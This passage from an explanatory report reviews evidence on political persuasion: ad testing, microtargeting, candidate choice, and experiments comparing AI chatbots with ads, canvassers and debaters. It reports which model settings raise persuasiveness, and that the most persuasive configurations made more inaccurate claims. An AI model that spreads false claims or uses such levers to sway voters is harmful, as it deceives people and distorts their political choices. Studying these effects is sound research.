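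Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that scholars and consultants consider important, including its tone, the emotion it aimed at, the kind of person speaking, and how many facts it contained. Features that worked in one set of races usually failed in another, so they were a poor guide to which advertisements would persuade. The only consistent exception was "pushiness", meaning how bluntly the advertisement told viewers what to think, which the assistants coded only for the two sets of races from 2020. In both sets it had a statistically significant link, in the same direction, with how much viewers liked the candidates, but not with how they planned to vote.

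To estimate the value of testing advertisements, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign. They assumed that an average advertisement wins votes at $200 each, that making one costs $15,000, and that testing costs $2.50 per participant. Under these assumptions, a campaign would do best to spend 10–13% of its media budget on making and testing alternatives.

| Media budget | Votes gained without testing | Votes gained with testing | Increase |
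|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | about 6,600 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | about 40,200 | 61% |

Testing benefits the richer campaign more, because it can afford to try more advertisements and broadcast the best one more often. In a race between these two campaigns, the richer one's advantage would grow from 20,000 votes to about 33,600. If both had $5 million and tested equally well, their gains would cancel out.

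The simulation assumes that the advertisement with the largest effect in a survey also has the largest effect on election day. Nobody has tested this properly, and some advertisements may make a strong first impression that fades quickly. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Four of the eight researchers had a financial interest in Swayable, although the other four analysed the data independently. Even so, testing is now routine in close races. Swayable alone tested advertisements for Democrats in every Senate race that the Cook Political Report, an election newsletter, rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022.

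### Why testing works where judgement fails

Political consultants get very little feedback to learn from. Someone who works on American general elections for 30 years sees about 15 of them. Each result has hundreds of causes, and the consultant never learns how a campaign would have gone with a different slogan. If the features of a good advertisement also change from one election to the next, much of what the consultant learns will soon be out of date. A more intelligent consultant would have the same poor evidence, and so would be little better at choosing messages, even if some messages were much better than others.

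A campaign can find its best advertisement without understanding why it works, provided it tests its advertisements on enough people. An AI that ran thousands of tests could therefore outperform a brilliant strategist without understanding politics any better.

But testing has diminishing returns too. Suppose the effects of advertisements follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is 51% of the average, as in the archive, and a test always identifies the best advertisement. The table shows how effective that advertisement would be, at Hewitt and colleagues' prices and with 1,000 participants per advertisement.

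| Advertisements tested | Expected effect of the best one, compared with the average | Cost of making them | Cost of testing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | $150,000 | $25,000 |
| 100 | 2.3 times | $1.5 million | $250,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 times | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| 10,000 | 3.0 times | $150 million | $25 million |

Trying ten advertisements instead of one raises the expected effect by about 80%, while trying 10,000 instead of 1,000 raises it by only 12%. Most of the expense is making the advertisements, and AI could nearly eliminate that cost, but trying them would still require paying people to watch.

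Real tests are also imprecise. If 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question about their vote, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.6 points. The true effects of presidential advertisements vary by only about 0.3 points, so the advertisement that scores best will often just have been lucky. Someone who tested 100 presidential advertisements this way would, on average, choose one only about 20% better than the average, while a perfect test would find one twice as good as the average. Reducing the noise to the size of the true differences would take about 22,000 participants and cost $54,000 for each advertisement. Adjusting statistically for participants' party and past opinions would lower the number of participants needed but not remove the problem.

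Advertisements differed more in the 2018 races, so the same test of 100 advertisements would on average have found one about twice as good as the mean. An AI that tests many messages should therefore gain most in contests where voters know little about the candidates. An unanswered advantage in advertising also has its largest effect in those contests.

An AI could do better than these calculations suggest. After each round of tests, it could write new advertisements based on the winners, so that later rounds started from a higher average. It could also treat every conversation with a voter as a test, which would give it far more data than a paid survey if voters were willing to talk and answer questions afterwards. If it could predict people's reactions accurately, it would hardly need participants. The practitioners' failure shows that such prediction is difficult for people, but it may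 still be possible.

### Choosing whom to persuade

Tests can also show a campaign which voters to approach. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, give two examples from Working America: the 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, and 9.3 votes per 100 conversations from targeting based on experiments in another state's Senate race.

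The 5.6 votes probably come from the 2.8-point gain for Hillary Clinton in Ohio, with each person who switched sides counted as two votes. If so, the figure is based on tracking voters' opinions rather than on a randomised comparison. Kalla and Broockman's full study contains four such estimates, for the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina. They average 0.9 points, give or take two, so the two published examples make targeting look more reliable than the full study does.

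Working America has since reported a more consistent result. It asked Kalla and Broockman to study its efforts to persuade its own members in Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania in 2022, and says they found a gain of 6.9 votes per 100 contacts, give or take 1.4. The figure appears in an appeal for donations, but if it is right, the effect was far larger than the near-zero average for campaign contact in general elections. Members may listen because they already have a connection with the organisation. If so, a new AI system couldn't get the same result just by copying the script.

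Many people fear microtargeting, in which a campaign sends each voter the message most likely to work on someone like them. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared it with simpler strategies. They first tested a set of messages to see which worked best on which people. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then divided more than 5,000 new participants into four groups. One group received messages chosen for each person's age, gender and party, another received random messages, a third received the single message that had done best overall, and the fourth was a control group.

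Targeted messages were more persuasive than the alternatives on immigration, but their advantage was much smaller on the other policy tested. Matching messages to one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as matching them to several. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", meaning matching on several characteristics at once.

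A shortage of data could explain why more detail didn't help. Three party groups, four age groups and two genders make 24 combinations, so a test on 1,000 people has about 42 in each. Chance would move the measured support in each group by nearly eight points, far more than any plausible difference between two messages. An AI with millions of test results could have enough data, but the extra detail would help only if people in different groups respond differently. Hewitt and colleagues found that advertisements had similar average effects on men and women, and somewhat larger ones on independents than on party supporters, which leaves fairly little for finer targeting to exploit.

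Language models have not clearly changed this. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tailored messages to readers' politics and demographics. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than its best generic message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring them nor letting people discuss the issue with the AI was clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

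*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reaches the opposite conclusion from four studies of advertisements that matched readers' personalities. It estimates that a typical improvement in the match would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000 viewers. However, participants rated how persuasive they found each advertisement, and the estimate counts people whose rating would cross the midpoint of a five-point scale. Someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind, especially if they already agree with it.

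In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Stafford argues that people are too ready to believe that personalisation gives messages extra persuasive power. He thinks the small gains it does bring probably come from ordinary persuasion, in which people respond to relevant facts and evidence. Knowing what a particular voter cares about could still help an AI pick the most relevant facts, but the experiments so far suggest that a good general message achieves most of the gain.

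### Hitler's speeches

Adolf Hitler seemed to win power through exceptional skill at persuasion. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while he travelled the country speaking to huge crowds. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether his speeches caused the rise. They reasoned that if campaigning had strong effects anywhere, it should have had them in his case.

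They collected data on Hitler's speeches and on the results of five national elections before the dictatorship, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places he visited and in similar places he did not. As an invented example, if the party had risen from 18% to 37% in the towns where he spoke and from 17% to 36% elsewhere, both would have risen by 19 points. The speeches would have added nothing, even though the party gained in every town he visited. The places compared have to be similar because the Nazis chose sensibly where to send him.

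Selb and Munzert found that Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi Party's results, with one exception. In the 1932 presidential runoff, the speeches gained him one or two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies, according to the popular-science site IFLScience. His opponent, the 84-year-old president Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances during the month-long campaign, which the researchers describe as "extraordinarily short, intense, and one-sided", as quoted in The Forward.

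Hitler's speeches made no visible difference when the other side was also campaigning, but they did in the 1932 presidential runoff, when the other side was silent. This is what we would expect if opposing campaigns cancel each other out. But the runoff is a single case, and it differed from the other elections in several ways, including the length of the campaign. The effect was also too small to change the result, since Hindenburg won by about 16 points.

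The study can't rule out that Hitler's skill affected the vote nationwide. Newspapers reported his speeches to people in towns he never visited, and comparing towns would miss any effect that was the same everywhere. The study also doesn't measure the effects of his choice of message, his control of the party or the work of its local activists. In Hamburg, mass marches by Nazi supporters raised the party's average vote, although voters in some areas turned against the party after seeing them.

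Hitler's career is poor evidence that superhuman charisma would win elections by itself, though people who imagine an AI with that ability often have someone like him in mind. The study does suggest that a gifted persuader gains more when no opponent responds. An AI able to campaign everywhere at once could create that situation if its opponent had no comparable system.

### Choosing the candidate

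Most of the evidence so far is about campaigning for a given candidate, but parties also choose their candidates. The political scientist Andrew Hall studied the effect of this choice in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), using House elections between 1980 and 2010. He looked at primaries in which a more extreme candidate and a more moderate one nearly tied, judging how extreme they were by who donated to them. The winner of such a close primary is nearly random, so districts where the extremist narrowly won should otherwise resemble those where the extremist narrowly lost.

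When the extremist won the primary, the party's vote share in the general election was about 9 to 13 percentage points lower, and its chance of winning the seat fell by 35 to 54 points. By comparison, moving from an extreme disadvantage in television advertising to an extreme advantage raised vote share by only 0.9 points in House races.

Hall's estimates reflect every difference between the extremists and the moderates, such as experience or the ability to raise money, not only their opinions. They also come from a period when more Americans were willing to vote for different parties for different offices. The penalty may be smaller now that party loyalty is stronger.

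More recent arguments about candidates have centred on "wins above replacement", a measure borrowed from baseball. Analysts estimate how an ordinary candidate of the same party would have done in the same district, and credit the actual candidate with the difference. A Democrat who wins by three points where an ordinary Democrat would have lost by two scores +5.

In 2025 two groups of analysts began to disagree about what these scores show. The election website Split Ticket calculated that moderate Democrats had a clear advantage over progressive ones. Morris, who built the FiftyPlusOne forecast, published rival scores in which moderates had a smaller advantage.

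The scores depend on what analysts decide to hold constant. Suppose the Democrat with a score of +5 raised twice as much money as the Republican, and that this was worth three points. A model that adjusts for money would reduce the score to +2. That adjustment is right if the money came from a national party that would have supported any candidate there, but wrong if donors gave because this candidate was unusually appealing. The score also reflects the opponent's weaknesses and luck. Beating expectations in several elections, against different opponents, is better evidence of skill than a single high score.

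Even a small advantage of one or two points would rival the largest effects of television advertising in races for most offices. But it would come from the choice of candidate, which parties make only once per race, so an AI could not learn about it from thousands of quick experiments, as it could with advertisements. The AI could ask survey participants to choose between imaginary candidates with different policies and backgrounds, and advise a party on whom to recruit. But a politician can't credibly adopt new beliefs every time the test results change, and in American primaries voters rather than strategists choose the nominee.

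## Whether AI persuades better than people and advertisements

Researchers can measure AI's persuasive effect more precisely than anyone has measured a strategist's, because an AI can hold thousands of conversations in a day and researchers can check after each one whether the person's opinion has changed. Almost all of these researchers paid people to talk and questioned them straight afterwards, so the results below are immediate effects on people willing to listen.

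Early comparisons with human persuaders found little difference. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined all seven eligible studies they could find up to May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. AI was more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, and the systems ranged from GPT-3 (2020) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), so the average is a poor guide to the newest systems.

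### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The AI argued for one of the two main candidates, chosen at random. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that the American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which the researchers had told to stay respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

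*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while an AI arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland reportedly shifted by about 10 points. The article's supplement gives results for all participants.

| Election | Participants | Gap on the preference scale | Gap in stated vote |
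|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each figure is the gap between people who talked with an AI promoting one candidate and people who talked with an AI promoting the other, so it combines two movements in opposite directions. Canadians and Poles moved only about 5 points from their own earlier answers towards the candidate the AI was promoting. That is the better estimate of what one campaign could gain from such a conversation if its rival had no AI. If both campaigns had one, the effects would largely cancel out.

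Average preference can also move by a different amount than votes do. On a scale from 0 (complete preference for Harris) to 100 (complete preference for Trump), ten Trump voters who all drop from 80 to 70 lower their average by 10 points without changing sides, while a single voter who drops from 52 to 48 changes sides but barely moves the average. In the United States, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked with an AI arguing for her, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked with one arguing for him. In Canada and Poland, stated votes moved roughly as much as preferences did.

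Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but that comparison uses the American group that moved most. The advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016 changed stated votes by 0.7 points on average. The AI's effect on stated votes was two to three times as large, though this comparison is also rough because the elections and study designs differed.

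The largest effects came from a ballot measure. Before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs, Lin and colleagues had an AI discuss the proposal with about 500 people. Among those without a strong view, people who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable, on a 100-point scale, than people who heard the case against. Strong opponents moved 15 points towards the proposal, and strong supporters moved 6 points away from it. Canvassers and advertisers also do best in low-information contests, so AI seems to have the most and least success with the same voters as they do.

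### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied which changes to a model make it more persuasive. They had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

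In this study, a model's size means the amount of computation its developers used to train it on text. *Post-training* is the later training that shapes how the model behaves.

| Change | Gain in persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 points |
| A newer GPT-4o of the same size, with different post-training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open-source models | 2.3 |
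| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The returns to size are fairly flat. Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same small amount, so

**persuasion effect ≈ constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computation)**

On this trend line, doubling a 10-point effect through model size alone would take about two million times as much computation. The trend was clear only among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Commercial models showed no reliable trend, and GPT-4o (11.8 points) was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger.

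Post-training can increase a model's persuasiveness more than size does. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second AI, the reward model in the table, on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The main model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. Campaigns do something similar when they test several advertisements and broadcast the best. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. But training a model to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

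Tailoring messages to the person helped very little. The researchers tried giving the model the participant's own explanation of their view, and training it on details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. The earlier paper *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* also found that GPT-4's generic messages worked as well as its tailored ones.

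The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. In those conditions, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, up from the usual 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, up from the usual 16%. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

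The errors don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, one of the senior researchers, suggested in Waldron's article that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

### Against real campaign advertisements

In 2025 Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements changed the share of people supporting a policy by almost exactly the same amount. On a finer five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better.

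Members of the same group got a different result with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on 12,988 people in August 2025. On in-state tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and the weakest of the four, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8. An advertisement raised it by 13.5.

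The chatbots also argued against raising the minimum wage, and moved opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault made the corresponding advertisement appear as a blank page, so the researchers used their 2025 result for it. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced that result from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots were more persuasive on either figure, but the immigration result is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the advertisement within the same experiment.

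Better models may not fully explain the change since 2025. In the earlier experiments, Chen and colleagues had told the chatbot to listen, show vulnerability and use simple language, based on canvasser training materials. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such instructions made models less persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The newer chatbots were told either to be as persuasive as possible or to use information. They also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, up from 281. Nobody has run the old models with the new instructions in this setting, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the instructions.

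Talking to the chatbots also took far more time than watching an advertisement. An advertisement lasting at most a minute had two thirds of the effect of a conversation of about seven turns, so it was much more effective per minute of a voter's attention.

In November 2025, the researchers tested four models on 6,157 people, with the model always arguing against the person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, the most persuasive model had about one and a half times the effect of the least persuasive. The ranking doesn't simply follow general ability, since Gemini 3 and GPT-5 were among the most capable models of their time but were well behind Claude.

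### Against debaters and canvassers

A skilled person is harder for AI to beat than a campaign advertisement, because a person can respond to what someone says. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several kinds of human persuader argue for the same ten British policies. Participants talked by text for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

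To find good persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited the top tenth to the main experiment. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group consisted of 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

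| Persuader | Persuasion effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 or 14 points, depending on the analysis. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with people, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

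Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their persuasive effect was 1 point higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points.

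The rules of the experiment may have held the human persuaders back, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while the other person was typing. The gap between AI and people might be smaller in speech, since people talk at around 150 words a minute and the debaters wrote only about 34. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a voter may listen differently to a friend or a well-known politician.

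### Whether the number of facts explains it

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better than people because it can fit more factual claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion effects. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people. Participants also rated the slowed AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only somewhat lower for how well it understood them.

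The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants could barely tell when their partner was wrong. The researchers don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

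The coached debaters don't fit this account very well. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive, and the debaters needed fewer turns. The best people therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the AI, which overtook them only when it could write at length.

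Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence against the account. They tested the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments, which was to rely on information, and it made no difference overall. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had an AI rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. The use of sources and numbers had no relationship with opinion change. Suggesting something the person could do, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relationship, but that could be because chatbots suggest action mostly to people who already seem to be changing their minds.

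Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that relevance matters more than quantity. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, and then had an AI argue against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, they removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI's persuasive effect didn't noticeably weaken when they halved the length of its replies, replaced the conversation with a single message, or warned people that the AI would try to change their minds. It weakened noticeably only when they forbade the AI to use evidence and arguments.

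Lin and colleagues got a similar result in Canada and Poland. When they told the AI not to use facts, the gap between the AIs supporting the two candidates fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may also make a model worse in other ways.

These results are easier to reconcile if the first few relevant facts produce most of the persuasive effect. A long reply cut in half still has plenty of room for those facts, but the slowed AI was limited to less than a fifth of its usual length. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, nearly seven times as many as the coached debaters, who wrote about 280, but its effect was about 40% larger.

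### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most of these experiments measure opinions, but campaigns need people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also led people to give slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition.

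The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, this is weak evidence that the effects are unrelated, because both results are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5.

The results for the instruction to use facts are more convincing. In the second experiment, this instruction was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The best strategy for getting signatures raised signing by 24 points. It let the AI combine all the others, which included stirring emotions and helping people plan exactly what they would do.

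The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, which campaigns would call persuasion, and gained signatures mainly among people who already had, which they would call mobilisation. An AI that is excellent at persuasion might therefore be the wrong tool for getting supporters to vote. Lin and colleagues found some sign that AI can also mobilise supporters. In the United States, each candidate's supporters said they were 2 to 3 points more likely to vote after talking with their own candidate's AI. But they were only predicting their behaviour, and signing a petition takes less effort than going to a polling station.

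AI has also competed with professionals at getting people to act. In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave new participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with 21.3 pence for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, so facts can prompt action if they are about the action's results.

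### How far people are from the limit

These results may mean that people differ little in persuasive skill and that AI persuades better because it says more. Within each group of human persuaders in the 2026 study, individuals typically differed by less than a point. The slowed AI only matched the coached debaters, even though it could draw on far more information than any of them. If so, a debate champion and a superhuman strategist would have about the same effect in 50 words, and greater intelligence would add little persuasive power, even though AI is ahead of people.

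Elite debaters had nearly twice the effect of ordinary people, and about twice after coaching. Some of that gap comes from preparation and money rather than skill, but its size makes it hard to call returns flat. They look flat mainly because all the effects are small relative to the 100-point scale.

The other reading is that human persuaders were never close to the limit of what a conversation can do. The AI's effect was about 40% larger than the coached debaters', with the same voters and the same policies. This is direct evidence against the idea that talented humans had already reached the limit, which Patel's reader had doubted. A campaign gains the same support whether the extra effect comes from eloquence or from fast typing.

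The two readings are compatible, because people were below the limit and the AI passed them by writing more. They lead to different expectations about future systems, though, because the amount a person can read is also limited. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, so someone who read for all 14 minutes would get through about 3,400 words, and the AI already wrote about 1,900. The increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points, and if that pattern continued, doubling the number of claims again would add two or three. Any larger gain in a conversation of that length would have to come from better arguments, the source of improvement that the tie between the slowed AI and the debaters gives the least reason to expect.

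Hackenburg and colleagues ran the debater and canvasser experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They used two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the older ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. The experiments didn't test how persuasive those are in 50 words, so the tie may not hold for them.

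## Whether AI persuasion reaches enough voters and lasts

Strong effects on paid study participants don't necessarily change an election result. A campaign has to get busy people's attention, and those people have to stay persuaded until they vote.

### The cost of one persuaded voter

In 2025 Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with a conventional video advertisement. They used a simple division:

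**cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ lasting effect**

Five weeks after people talked to the chatbot, their support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants was still 5 points higher than it would otherwise have been. A three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy did equally well. At that rate, reaching 20 people persuades one of them for at least five weeks.

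Viewers at home would pay less attention to the video, so Chen and colleagues counted only 1% of its lasting 5-point effect, the lowest of the 12 experts' estimates. On that assumption, a campaign must show the video 2,000 times to persuade one person. Political practitioners told them that showing an unskippable YouTube advertisement 1,000 times cost about $50 during the 2024 campaign, so persuading one voter would cost about $100.

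The researchers compared three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, advertised there again with an offer of $1 for a conversation, and calculated the cost of hiring people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

| Method | Cost per contact | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
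| Chatbot, people hired on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |

The comparison assumes that the video loses 99% of its effect outside the survey and that the chatbot loses none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot because, judging from the transcripts, people from Prolific seemed easier to persuade or engage than people from Meta.

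The chatbot's advantage disappears under slightly different assumptions. If the video kept just over 2% of its effect, it would cost $48 per persuaded voter, the same as the cheapest chatbot method. If it kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost between $340 and $530. The price of advertising matters too. By Google's figures, 1,000 showings cost $2.70 to $8.10, which would make the video cheaper than the chatbot even if it lost 99% of its effect.

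However, a price of $7 is hard to believe, because Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimate that television advertising costs $125 to $365 per vote in races for governor, senator and president. The pessimistic 1% assumption gives a figure closer to theirs. But there are no election results to check the chatbot's price against, so Chen and colleagues were comparing a plausible real-world price for advertising with a price for AI based on survey results.

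Stronger models would lower the cost, but not drastically. If the same share of the newer chatbots' 20.3-point effect on the tuition question lasted five weeks, the lasting effect would be 7.8 points and the cost would fall to between $31 and $47. Cheaper computing would hardly help, because the model accounted for only about five cents of the $3.68 that each unpaid Meta conversation cost, and advertising accounted for the rest.

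A campaign would run out of willing people before it ran out of money. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking with all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Perhaps 165 of those would be in Michigan, which has about 3% of the country's population. Meta has far more users, but few of them would talk to the chatbot even for $1. At the prices in that test, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would cost about $4 million, a small sum for a presidential candidate. That would yield about 57,000 votes, or about 90,000 with the newer models, and spending more would not help. A campaign might do worse, because a university ran the test and people respond more readily to universities.

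### One reply in a hundred

In spring 2026 the campaign group Defend Our Courts, which backs Democratic-aligned judges, tried AI conversations on a much larger scale. It hired the start-up Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election on 7 April, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), one message introduced a "virtual assistant" that would answer questions about Taylor's record at any time before election day. By its own count, the group texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 replied. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the conversations took less than three weeks.

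If each conversation had raised support for Taylor by 4 points, 10,000 conversations would have produced about 400 votes, or 200 if half the effect had faded before election day. That assumes about twice the effect the AI had on stated votes for Kamala Harris in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. Even 400 votes would be less than one for every 2,000 people texted. Plain reminders raised turnout by 0.25 points in the Vote.org experiment, and with the same effect, sending them to 1.1 million supporters would have produced about 2,750 votes.

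The real number could be higher. Wisconsin's judicial candidates have no party label on the ballot, and a co-founder of Defend Our Courts said most residents were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the election. Persuasion usually works best under these conditions. With an effect of 10 points, the conversations would have won 1,000 votes.

It could also be much lower, because some people may have replied only to ask where to vote, to tell the assistant to stop, or to say that they already supported Taylor. Another company in the business says that 10–20% of people who reply to its AI go on to exchange ten or more texts. If that was true in Wisconsin, only 1,000 to 2,000 people had a conversation as long as those in the experiments, and a 4-point effect on them would amount to 40 to 80 votes.

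Taylor's victory doesn't help settle the matter. Vorpahl and Howell (2026) describe the race as one of the state's most lopsided in years. It was also quiet. The two candidates raised $6.5 million between them, while candidates and outside groups had spent $144.5 million on the previous year's Supreme Court race.

### How a campaign could find out

Defend Our Courts could have run a randomised test, but the obvious design would have failed. If it had withheld its texts from a random group of voters and compared them with everyone else, it would have been looking for an effect of less than 0.04 points, which is too small for any survey to detect.

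Kalla and Broockman solved the same problem with canvassers by comparing only people who opened the door. Convos could have randomly assigned the people who replied to either an assistant that promoted Taylor or one that only explained how to vote. With 5,000 people in each group, chance would typically move the difference in support by one point, so an effect of 4 points would be clear. But if only a tenth of them answered a survey afterwards, chance would move the difference by about three points, and the same effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

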